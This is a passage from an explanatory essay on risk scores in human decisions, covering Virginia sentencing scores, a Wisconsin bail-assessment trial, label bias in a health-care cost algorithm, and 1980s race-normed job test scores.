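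The data cover less than three months before the law, and the true difference between the two effects, estimated at 8 points, could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 15. Black defendants also gained, since about 9 more in every 100 of those covered avoided money bail. Someone who mainly wants fewer people to face money bail could welcome the law even though it widened the gap.

### Sentencing and youth in Virginia

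A judge setting bail is supposed to consider whether the defendant will return to court and stay out of trouble, while a judge passing sentence must also consider how much the offender is to blame. In the early 2000s, Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep many low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the score changed judges' sentences but did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

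In a 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just below and just above the cut-off under which the guidelines recommended an alternative to incarceration. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Since the two groups had nearly the same risk, the recommendation evidently affected sentencing. Even so, judges gave an alternative to fewer than half of the people for whom the guidelines recommended one.

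Stevenson and Doleac estimated the tool's overall effect by comparing offenders it covered with offenders it did not, before and after its introduction. Sentences became shorter for people with low scores and longer for people with high scores, so total incarceration hardly changed. If the score had helped judges identify the riskier offenders, this shift should have reduced reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence of a reduction, and judges appeared to use the score less over time.

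They attribute at least part of this to how judges treat young offenders. Young people reoffend more often, so age counts heavily in the score, but judges have long considered them less to blame and so given them lighter sentences. The table shows how sentences changed for offenders under 23, compared with older ones.

| | Chance of incarceration | Sentence length |
|---|---|---|
| Actual change with the tool | +4 points | +12% |
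| Change if judges had followed every recommendation | +15 points | +53% |

A judge who gives a 20-year-old probation despite a high score may accept the estimated chance of another crime and still think that prison would be undeserved, so such overrides are not necessarily errors. Stevenson and Doleac therefore suspect that earlier research exaggerated how badly judges predict. In a 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, letting an algorithm choose whom to detain before trial reduced crime by up to 24% without jailing more people. Some of that reduction could come from jailing young people whom judges had released on purpose.

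If the tool's builders had tried to protect young offenders by leaving out age or lowering their scores, some might have received an allowance for youth twice, once in the score and once from the judge. An accurate score at least lets the judge see how much risk leniency involves.

Stevenson and Doleac considered two other explanations for the lack of any fall in crime. One was that prison might make high-risk people more likely to reoffend, but they found that it made them less likely to for up to seven years after sentencing. The evidence gives more support to the other explanation, that the score might be too weak to help. Even a tool they built themselves explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended. For comparison, a score that split offenders into two equal groups, with reoffending risks of 42% and 58%, would explain about 2.6%. That is enough to rank people usefully, but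 a judge who has read the file may already know most of what the score shows.

The tool had no detectable effect on racial disparities across the state, though it could have moderately lengthened Black offenders' sentences relative to those of white offenders. Disparities grew in the courts that responded to it most. In those courts, according to the Equal Justice Initiative, a legal nonprofit, Black defendants became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than similar white defendants, and their sentences were 17% longer. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, but judges in those courts also sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

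In a separate study, Yi-Jen Ho examined more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024), Ho found that the recommendations reduced jail time for low-risk offenders, but that judges appeared to discriminate against Black offenders. The first finding is compatible with Stevenson and Doleac's, since sentences can become shorter for low-risk people and longer for others.

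Virginia used another score for sex offenders, and its results support Albright's theory about blame. The guidelines used it only to permit longer sentences for people at high risk. Their sentences rose, but everyone else's fell by more, so sex offenders spent less time in prison on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political protection, an idea they call the "Willie Horton hypothesis" after an offender featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s.

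### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

The studies in Kentucky and Virginia rely on comparisons over time or between neighboring scores, which other changes could distort. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a trial. A court employee numbered cases as they arrived, and in effect chance determined whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool that estimates pretrial risk from nine facts. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* reports that cases were assigned over 30 months between 2017 and 2019.

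The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. With or without the assessment, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the defense about the defendant's job, family and time in the area. The assessment, when provided, included an overall recommendation that the judge could ignore. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the political scientist Kosuke Imai and co-authors reported from early data that providing the assessment had little overall effect on the judges' decisions, on defendants' later behavior or on existing racial differences.

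It is harder to tell whether the assessment made decisions more accurate, because nobody can observe what a defendant given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Randomization makes the two sets of cases alike on average, so each should contain about the same number of people who would offend if given a signature bond. Suppose that in 1,000 cases without the assessment, judges give 680 signature bonds and 130 of those defendants offend. In another 1,000 cases with it, they give 700 and 140 offend. The assessment has then led judges to give signature bonds to 10 more people who offend, and 10 more people who would not offend have avoided cash bail, though nobody can identify them.

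*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Imai et al., 2024) found that the AI recommendations did not make the judges' decisions more accurate, and that following them automatically would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge.

One reason for caution is that the same judges handled cases with and without the assessment. Judges who see it only some of the time may respond to it differently from judges who always see it, and may apply what they learn from it to cases where they don't see it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulated judges based on the Dane County data to examine how such differences in response would change the estimated effect.

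A related trial in four Utah counties should make it easier to study why judges depart from the assessment. *Triage Score* (2026) explains that Utah's judges decided from files in an online system, without a hearing, so researchers could see everything the judges saw. In Dane County, by contrast, a judge might have reacted to something in the courtroom that isn't in any dataset.

### Few judges improve on the algorithm

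Overrides are valuable if judges know something relevant that the score leaves out. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) tested this with bail judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. The law tells these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so their decisions are a fairer test of their predictions than Virginia's sentences would be. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most did no better than if they had chosen the cases at random.

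Some overrides may reflect the news more than the defendant. Albright cites a later version of the study, which found that judges became harsher after the arrest of an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges facing reelection were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and rates of misconduct barely changed.

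These findings appear to conflict with Dane County, where the judges did better than the recommendations. The judges there may have been better than those in Kentucky and Virginia, or the recommendations worse. A recommendation also combines a ranking of defendants with a cut-off, and a badly placed cut-off can make it less accurate than a judge even if the ranking is good.

The result from Angelova and colleagues counts against the advice to let a person decide. If it holds elsewhere, most judges who depart from an accurate score make decisions less accurate. But it does not support altering the score, because a judge whose overrides are close to random will not correct the errors that an adjustment introduces. Courts could instead track how each judge's overrides turn out and require better reasons from judges with poor records. They would still have to decide which departures count as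 mistakes, because some judges depart from scores to be lenient to young defendants.

### How a judge reads a race-blind score

Virginia's score did not use race as an input, which many people consider a minimum condition of fairness. Leaving race out guarantees that an automated system makes the same decision for people who are alike in every other respect. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2023) show in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* that this guarantee can fail when a person makes the decision.

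Suppose a judge sees equal numbers of Black and white defendants with identical records. 20% of the white defendants and 25% of the Black defendants would reoffend, but the judge believes the gap is 20 percentage points. A race-blind score gives everyone the average risk, 22.5%. The judge accepts that average but still assumes a 20-point gap, and so estimates the risk at 12.5% for white defendants and 32.5% for Black defendants. A score that used race would give 20% and 25%, and a judge who trusted it would see that the gap was only 5 points.

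| | Race-blind score | Score that uses race |
|---|---|---|
| Difference if the score decides automatically | 0 points | 5 points |
| Difference if the judge decides and fully trusts the score | 20 points | 5 points |

Judges may not trust the score completely. In the model, the judge's final estimate of the difference is a weighted average of the real difference, D, and the difference the judge believed in beforehand, B:

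wD + (1 − w)B.

The weight w is larger when the score draws on more past cases, when individual outcomes vary less, and when the judge is less sure of the earlier belief. If w is 80%, the difference in the judge's estimates in the example falls to 8 points. With a race-blind score it stays at 20 points, however much data the score draws on, because the score contains no information about the difference between the groups.

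The result depends on the judge exaggerating the difference between the two groups. A judge who believed there was no difference would treat them alike when given a race-blind score, and would start treating them differently after seeing one that used race. The model also assumes that the judge wants to be accurate but is mistaken. Better information will not change the mind of a judge who prefers one group, or who fears political backlash for releasing members of a particular group.

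Gillis and colleagues tested the idea with gender. They asked people to estimate test-takers' math scores from their age, gender and education. Each participant also saw the average score of similar test-takers, either for men and women combined or for each separately. Women had done better, but participants who saw the combined averages predicted on average that men had. Those who saw separate averages predicted no clear difference.

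The preliminary results support the model's prediction, but the cause differs somewhat from the one in the model. Participants misunderstood how age and education related to math performance among women and among men, but they did not seem to rate women below men with the same profile. The participants were not judges, and the task did not involve race or crime.

The model implies that adjusting scores for parity creates a worse problem for judges than an altered statin score does for doctors. A doctor with a conversion table could recover the real risk, but a judge who knows that someone has altered a score to make two groups look alike, without knowing by how much, has to guess the size of the correction. If the judge exaggerates the difference between the groups, the defendants the adjustment was meant to protect could end up worse off than with the original score. With the judge in the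 example, an accurate score that included race would protect those defendants best. It would not solve the problem in Kentucky, where judges responded differently to the same recommendation.

### Who answers for the decision?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, doubts that having a person make the final decision is much of a safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that they rest on an untested assumption that people can spot and correct an algorithm's errors, though the evidence suggests that people do this poorly. Such policies can therefore do harm by making it easier for a government to adopt a faulty or controversial tool, because officials can say that a person is in charge.

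Green also argues that oversight lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility. If a decision goes wrong, the vendor can say that the tool only gives advice, and the official can say that the tool recommended it. Albright's findings suggest that being able to shift blame can affect decisions. Albright also quotes a report that judges in New York, after the state's bail reform, "routinely stated" that they released people only because the law forced them to. In Kentucky, shifting blame was useful because it let judges be more lenient. But a recommendation to detain would also protect a judge who jailed people needlessly, and the complaints of those jailed would be easier to ignore.

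In *Algorithmic Realism*, a book published in October 2026, Green argues more broadly that algorithms should be judged by what happens when people use them. In an interview in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice* (Hendrix, 2026), Green says that a tool can satisfy measures of accuracy and fairness and still fail because its users misunderstand the information or don't want it. Green's first example is a project in Memphis that predicted which properties needed investment, though the city didn't have the money to act on the predictions. The criticism applies to both sides of the argument over COMPAS, because equal error rates and equal calibration are properties of a score and its cut-off, and a judge may not follow either the score or the cut-off.

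The usual reply is that judges make mistakes without algorithms too, so a tool should be compared with the decisions they would otherwise have made. Stevenson and Doleac make this point about race, citing substantial evidence that human predictions of crime are racially biased. A tool that is unfair by some measure may still improve on the decisions judges make without it.

That is the right comparison, but it doesn't always favor the tool. In Allegheny County, the racial gap was smaller with the tool than before it. In Kentucky it was larger, although both groups received more lenient bail, and in Virginia the tool made no detectable difference statewide. The reply also doesn't address Green's point about responsibility, since before a tool is introduced it is at least clear that the judge made the decision.

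Green proposes that before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its staff can oversee the tool as planned. The public would be able to review both the justification and the evidence. Dane County's trial provides evidence of that kind. Kentucky applied its recommendation across the whole state at once, and researchers found the racial gap only when they examined the records years later.

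## Health-care management: a score calibrated to cost instead of need

Calibration compares a score with a recorded outcome. If the record understates one group's needs more than another's, a perfectly calibrated score can still send help to the wrong people. This problem, called label bias, is the most serious limit on the advice to leave scores unadjusted, because practitioners usually check a score only against that same record.

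The best-documented case is a commercial score that US health systems use to find patients with complex needs. They offer these patients "high-risk care management", which includes dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The program is expensive, so places are limited. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply scores of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

### The same cost, but more illness

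Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The score used the previous year's insurance claims and left out race. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the program. For those above the 55th, the hospital asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

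The score predicts how much a patient's care will cost in the coming year, and it did so about equally well for both groups.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic illnesses at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

At the automatic cut-off, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Laboratory results also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same score.

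The cause was that providers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. They had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and doctors' own biases. Whatever the reasons, an accurate prediction of cost would understate Black patients' needs.

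Comparing total spending would not have revealed this. Black patients were much sicker, so they cost more on average than white patients ($8,442 against $7,540).

To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who automatically qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real score could be expected to achieve that increase, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a score has to predict, and gave the freed places only to Black patients, although some sicker white patients had missed out too.

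### A worked example

Suppose each chronic illness leads to $5,000 of care a year in group A but only $4,000 in group B, where people find it harder to see a doctor. Each group has 50 people with five illnesses and 50 with four, and everyone else has three or fewer. A score predicts each person's yearly cost exactly, and a program enrolls everyone whose predicted cost is $20,000 or more.

| | Group A | Group B |
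|---|---|---|
| Cost of a person with five illnesses | $25,000 (selected) | $20,000 (selected) |
| Cost of a person with four illnesses | $20,000 (selected) | $16,000 (not selected) |
| Number selected | 100 | 50 |

The score is perfectly calibrated for cost, but people who cost $20,000 have four illnesses in group A and five in group B. If the program filled the same 150 places by number of illnesses, it would take all 100 people with five illnesses and half of those with four, or about 75 people from each group. More data about spending would not help, since the score already predicts spending perfectly.

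### Predicting illness instead

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. None used race. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Predicted outcome | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
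| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, without any parity adjustment. Predicting cost made some sense, since health systems run these programs partly to save money. But the programs work mainly by preventing emergencies, and the model trained on illness identified patients with avoidable costs almost as well as the one trained on total cost.

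The researchers then contacted the vendor, which Healthcare Finance News identified as Optum. The vendor repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. When the two retrained the score to predict a mixture of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients with the same score fell by 84%.

### Diabetes that no doctor has found

A count of chronic illnesses comes partly from doctors' diagnoses, which can also be biased. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues showed this with the survey they used to study diabetes screening. They trained a second model to predict only whether a doctor had ever diagnosed the person with diabetes, then compared its scores with the survey's fuller record, which included a blood test for everyone.

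The model understated risk for every group, but most for Black, Asian and Hispanic people, even though race was one of its inputs. The researchers think the larger error for these groups is partly due to their having less access to care. Suppose a white patient and a Black patient each have a 2% risk of diabetes, and doctors have diagnosed nine in ten cases among similar white patients but seven in ten among similar Black patients. A model trained on diagnoses would score the white patient at 1.8% and the Black patient at 1.4%. With a cut-off of 1.5%, only the white patient would get a test.

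Screening is supposed to find the people who are missing from the record. Checking calibration against diagnoses would not reveal the problem, and recalibrating to them would not fix it. For the same reason, a care-management score trained on recorded illness probably still understates the needs of people who rarely see a doctor, although much less than one trained on cost.

### When more information makes a score worse

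Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that adding an input can make a risk score worse when the recorded outcome is biased, though model builders usually assume that an extra input can only help. Their main example is arrest, which is used as a stand-in for offending in courts' risk scores.

Suppose people in every neighborhood commit an average of six offenses a year. Police make an arrest for half of the offenses in a heavily policed neighborhood and a quarter in a lightly policed one. Two men were each arrested twice last year, and each man's offending will move halfway back towards the average next year.

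| | Heavily policed neighborhood | Lightly policed neighborhood |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Offenses last year | 4 | 8 |
| Expected offenses next year | 5 | 7 |
| Expected arrests next year | 2.5 | 1.75 |

A score based only on past arrests is the same for both men. Adding the neighborhood makes the score better at predicting arrests, but the man who will commit fewer offenses now gets the higher risk score.

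The general result compares a simple model, which uses inputs X, with a full model that has extra inputs. Write Y for the true outcome, S for the simple model's prediction and F for the full model's, with both models trained as well as possible on the recorded outcome. Then

E[(F − Y)²] − E[(S − Y)²] ≥ −2 E[Cov(F, Y | X)].

The left side is the additional error from using the full model. If, among people with the same X, those whom the full model scores higher tend to have lower true outcomes, the right side is positive and the full model is certain to be worse. In the simplest case, a builder should leave out an input that raises the recorded outcome but lowers the true one, or the reverse, among people who are otherwise alike. If the record differs from the truth only by random error, more information helps, as is usually assumed.

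Nobody observes the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues took records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county and simulated their later offending under different assumptions. Leaving out the neighborhood improved predictions of offending if people arrested in heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age and arrest record, but worsened predictions if those people offended sufficiently more. The arrest data cannot show which assumption is true, and the same uncertainty affects the defense of COMPAS, which relies on rearrest rates.

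In health care, the researchers could test the idea more directly with a synthetic copy of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. They trained two models to predict cost. One had 150 inputs, including past spending and demographics such as race, and the other had only the 128 that described current health. At every program size, the smaller model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic illnesses the next year, and it enrolled more Black patients. Race had improved the diabetes model because the outcome there included a blood test for everyone, but when the outcome is spending, race and past costs mostly help the model predict who gets care.

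### Would a parity adjustment have helped?

Equal decision rates would have made the hospital's program less fair. Black patients were 12% of the sample but nearly 18% of those who automatically qualified. Equalizing the rates would have taken places away from them, even though their health warranted more.

Parity can miss the problem, as a small change to the worked example shows. Suppose group B is the same size as group A but has twice as many people with four and five illnesses. The cost score now selects 100 people from each group, so the decision rates are equal, but filling the 200 places by illness would take about 67 people from group A and 133 from group B. Equalized odds would not reveal the fault either, because the score predicts cost perfectly and an analyst who counts errors against recorded cost will find none in either group.

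An adjustment can offset the bias if someone knows its direction and size. In the example, lowering group B's cut-off from $20,000 to $16,000 would hold both groups to the same standard of four illnesses. Justifying such a change requires an estimate of the bias, and equality of some statistic between the groups is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify it.

Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, pays private plans according to a formula that predicts each member's spending. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (Reitsma, McGuire and Rose, 2025) tested a close copy of the formula on 4.4 million people. The copy predicted an average of $691 more per Black beneficiary than Medicare actually spent. Recalibrating by race would therefore cut payments for Black beneficiaries because they had received less care.

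Reitsma and colleagues did the opposite. They estimated how much Medicare would spend on Black beneficiaries if it treated them like white beneficiaries of the same age and sex, in the same county, with the same number of diagnoses. They therefore added $518 per person to the formula's prediction. They set similar targets for other minority groups, and meeting all of them reduced the formula's fit by less than 0.1 percentage points, from 12.7%.

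The adjustment had little downside, but its size depends on the estimate behind it. If Black beneficiaries have more undiagnosed illness, $518 is too low. The researchers offer their targets only as examples and want wide consultation before anyone adopts one. Unlike a clinical score, the formula sets payments to insurers, so no doctor will mistake its output for a patient's actual risk.

Adjusting by group also fails to correct errors within each group. Lowering the cut-off for all Black patients doesn't change how they rank against each other, so those with good access to care still rank above equally sick patients who rarely see a doctor. A model trained to predict illness instead of cost can correct the ranking within each group, including among white patients. Where a better outcome than cost is available, training the model on it is the better remedy, and the resulting score can be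 left unadjusted.

### Would a doctor notice?

At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors could correct the score because they saw information from each patient's health records and insurance claims before deciding whom to enroll. The researchers compared the patients who enrolled, 1.3% of the sample, with those whom other selection methods would have chosen for the same number of places.

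| How patients enter the program | Black share |
|---|---|
| Actual enrollment | 19.2% |
| Random choice among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Worst predicted health, ignoring the cost score | 29.2% |

The doctors' choices were hardly different from a random draw among patients with similar scores, and the researchers report no statistically significant difference. Choosing the sickest patients at each score would have removed most of the bias without changing the score. Enrollment also depended on administrative rules, so the doctors were not responsible for all of the shortfall.

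Screeners in Allegheny County partly compensated for faulty scores, but those faults varied from family to family, and the correct records were on another screen. A doctor may notice that one patient is sicker than the score suggests, but it is much harder to notice that scores are too low for Black patients in general, because that takes a comparison across thousands of people. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, makes this point about a sepsis alarm that hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone had independently tested it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

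### Have the tools changed?

Obermeyer and colleagues tested their fix successfully and hoped to include it in a future version of the vendor's score, but the trial doesn't show that hospitals ever received it. *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) found only seven studies that tried to reduce bias in existing models or datasets, including one on the care-management score.

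Some programs have changed what they predict. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (2026) follows 9,266 Medicaid patients, about half of whom moved from a ranking by risk to one by expected benefit. Ranking by expected benefit is closer to the purpose of care management, since the sickest patients are not always the ones it can help most.

Ranking patients by expected benefit can also introduce bias. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) discusses a lung cancer model that ranks people by the years of life a scan would save. Black Americans have shorter lives on average, partly because of poverty and where they live, so such a model may give them lower priority. The review also describes a more straightforward improvement in heart scores. An early score predicted only coronary disease and so left out heart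 failure, which is more common among Black people. The newer PREVENT equations include it.

Developers can now check for label bias before they build a model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a measure of how differently a model learns about each group from a given outcome. Among high-risk patients, it found a clear difference between Black and white patients when the outcome was cost, but no significant difference when it was chronic illness. Among lower-risk patients, it found differences for every outcome, so an outcome that passes the check at one level of risk may still fail at another. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024), a set of consensus recommendations, asks publishers of health data to flag outcomes at high risk of bias. One of its examples of an outcome derived from a proxy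 is cost used to represent need.

US law also bars health providers that receive federal money from discriminating through decision-support tools. A 2024 rule gave them until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify such tools, but the government's plans for enforcement had become less clear, according to the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* (2025). In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that a court had struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions. HHS promised to keep enforcing its protections against race discrimination, but its announcement did not mention decision-support tools.

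## US job tests, 1981 to 1991: scores adjusted by race, then banned

Most of the parity adjustments described so far have been tried only in simulations or on old data, but in the 1980s US government employment offices used one on real job seekers. They ranked people by how their aptitude test scores compared with those of others of the same race or ethnicity. In 1989 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences recommended that the government keep adjusting scores in some form. Congress banned such adjustments in 1991.

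### How the offices converted scores

The US Employment Service, part of the Department of Labor, supports state offices that refer job seekers to employers. In 1981 it began encouraging states to rank applicants for almost any job by their scores on the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), a test of cognitive, perceptual and motor skills. By 1989, 40 states were doing so in at least one office, according to the National Academies' *The VG-GATB Program*. The *Los Angeles Times*' *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test* (1991) reported that about 600,000 people took the test each year.

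Black applicants scored about one standard deviation below white applicants on average, so a typical Black applicant did better than only about 16% of white applicants. The gap for Hispanic applicants was about half as large. Offices that ranked people by raw score would have referred few Black or Hispanic applicants. Since 1971, US courts had treated unequal results as evidence of discrimination unless the employer could show the test was relevant to the job. *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* (Gottfredson, 1994) explains that the Employment Service therefore expected most employers to avoid such a test.

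The Employment Service responded with within-group scoring, which critics called race-norming. An office first turned each person's test results into five scores, one for each broad family of jobs. It then looked up each score in a table for the person's group (Black, Hispanic or "other") to find what percentage of sampled workers from that group had scored lower. Finally, it merged the three groups into one list and referred people from the top.

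The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* (1989) gives an example from one large family of jobs, in which a Black applicant needed a raw score of 283 to reach the 70th percentile and a white applicant needed 327. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the averages are one standard deviation apart, as they were in the samples for these jobs, then the standard deviation is 44 points and the averages are about 260 for Black applicants and 304 for white ones. A raw score of 283 would then be at the 70th percentile for Black applicants but the 32nd for white applicants. A white applicant with a raw score of 320 would get a percentile score of 64 and rank below a Black applicant with 283.

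Employers saw the same score, 70, for the applicants with raw scores of 283 and 327. They received a general explanation of the method, but not the applicant's group or the conversion tables, so they could not work out the raw score. Applicants knew even less. Reason's *Civil Rights* describes a man who took the test in Virginia in 1989. According to his handout, a score of 50 meant he had beaten 49% of test takers nationwide. The committee called this way of reporting scores to applicants deceptive.

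### The committee's argument from error rates

In 1986 the Department of Justice objected that within-group scoring discriminated against white applicants. The Employment Service agreed not to expand the practice until a National Academy of Sciences committee had reviewed it. John Hartigan and Alexandra Wigdor edited the committee's report.

The committee found that the test predicted job performance, but not very well. The National Academies' *Central Recommendations* puts the average correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings at about 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction. At that correlation, people who scored at the 16th percentile on the test would, on average, perform at the 38th percentile on the job.

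The committee illustrated the consequences with a study of carpenters who were already employed, using arbitrary cut-offs for passing the test and for being a good worker.

| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers who failed the test | 15% (11 of 71) | 50% (8 of 16) |
| Poor workers who passed the test | 45% (9 of 20) | 17% (5 of 29) |
| People who passed and were good workers | 87% (60 of 69) | 62% (8 of 13) |
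| People who failed but were good workers | 50% (11 of 22) | 25% (8 of 32) |

If passing counts as a flag and good work as the outcome, the first two rows are the false negative and false positive rates. Good Black carpenters were more than three times as likely to fail the test as good white ones. But the last two rows show that Black carpenters did worse on the job than white carpenters with the same test result, so each side could find support in the same data, as with COMPAS.

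The committee accepted that the test was not biased against Black applicants in the usual sense and, if anything, slightly overestimated how well they would perform. It also accepted that the errors were due to low scores, not race, since an able white worker with a low score was also likely not to be referred. But a larger share of able Black workers had low scores. The committee concluded that the test's failings "should not fall more heavily on the social groups already burdened" by discrimination, and recommended adjusting scores so that able workers in each group had about the same chance of referral.

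A weak test produces this imbalance even when it predicts equally well for everyone. Suppose two groups' average test scores are one standard deviation apart and the correlation with performance is 0.3 in each group. The test then predicts a gap in performance of only 0.3 standard deviations. That difference in performance accounts for 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, of the gap in scores. Among people who do the job equally well, a gap of 0.91 remains. If m is the gap in average scores and r is the correlation, the adjustment that removes the difference between equally good workers is

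(1 − r²) × m.

Within-group scoring adds all of m. The two methods give nearly the same result when the correlation is 0.3, but at 0.9 the performance-based adjustment would add only 0.19 standard deviations, so within-group scoring would greatly overcompensate.

### What the adjustment cost

The committee estimated how much accuracy each method would lose if 30% of applicants came from minority groups and offices referred a fifth of the majority applicants. Referral by raw score would send employers only 4% of the minority applicants. Within-group scoring would raise that to 20% but lower the correlation between scores and job performance from 0.22 to 0.20. Since the benefit of using a test is roughly proportional to this correlation, employers would lose about a tenth of that benefit, or about a fifth if the test overestimated minority applicants' performance.

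The committee considered these losses small compared with the effect on minority applicants. It added that the loss would be trivial for an employer who hired one applicant in three, but larger for an employer with 10 or 20 good candidates for each job.

It also wanted to stop hiding the difference in predicted performance, so it proposed giving employers two figures for each applicant: the within-group percentile, with the group named, and an unadjusted estimate of the chance that the applicant would be an above-average worker. By that estimate, the applicants with raw scores of 283 and 327 would have chances of about 44% and 57%. An employer who saw only a 70 for both would miss this difference, and one who saw their percentiles on a common scale, 32 and 70, would probably exaggerate it.

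The committee also asked the government to consider referring everyone who qualified under either ranking. In its example, an employer with two openings asks to see four people. Ranking by raw scores would refer three white applicants and one Black applicant, and ranking by within-group scores would refer one white applicant and three Black applicants. The combined rule would refer all six people on the two lists, and the employer would choose among them. White applicants would face more competition, but none would lose a referral. Like the later advice for programs with limited places, the proposal pursues equity in the selection and still gives the decision maker an unadjusted estimate.

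### The objections

Gottfredson, a critic of the committee, reworked the carpenter data to show what would happen if the adjustment made good Black and white carpenters about equally likely to pass.

| Black carpenters | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers who failed the test | 50% (8 of 16) | 13% (2 of 16) |
| Poor workers who passed the test | 17% (5 of 29) | 59% (17 of 29) |
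| People who passed and were good workers | 62% (8 of 13) | 45% (14 of 31) |

The adjustment would let through two more poor workers for each additional good one. If an employer hired everyone who passed, Black carpenters would be less than a third of the workforce but about two-thirds of its poor workers. Gottfredson warned that being Black would then be strongly associated with being a poor worker, so the policy could strengthen the prejudice it was meant to offset.

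These figures come from only 45 Black carpenters. The test overestimated Black workers' performance by more than usual in this occupation, so the effect would normally be smaller. The figures also depend on supervisors' ratings, which the committee warned might be biased. If supervisors underrated Black carpenters, some of the 17 "poor" workers were good ones. This label bias would also cast doubt on the finding that the test overestimated Black workers. But the direction of Gottfredson's result does not depend on such bias, because lowering a cut-off to pass more good workers will usually pass more poor ones too.

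Gottfredson also argued that the adjustment was poorly matched to the people the test harmed. The test wrongly rejects some low scorers of every race, but the adjustment went to every Black and Hispanic applicant and to nobody else. Among those applicants, it mainly helped the higher scorers, because offices referred people from the top of the list. This is a strong objection to using race to decide who gets the adjustment. The point about higher scorers is weaker, because nobody can tell in advance which rejected applicants would do well in the job, and those just below the cut-off are the most likely to do so.

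The dispute over individual rights was independent of these numbers. The National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law* reports that William Bradford Reynolds, then head of the Justice Department's civil rights division, considered racial classifications presumptively unconstitutional, whether meant to help or to harm. On this view, the white applicant with a 320 has a complaint even if the adjustment costs employers nothing. Burke Marshall, who had held the same post in the 1960s, replied that discrimination had been directed at Black people as a group, so a remedy could not be limited to individuals who could prove they were its victims.

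### The same argument twenty years earlier

Gottfredson complained that the committee had revived a definition of fairness that test experts had discredited in 1976. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces that earlier debate, which began after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and produced most of the fairness measures that computer scientists rediscovered.

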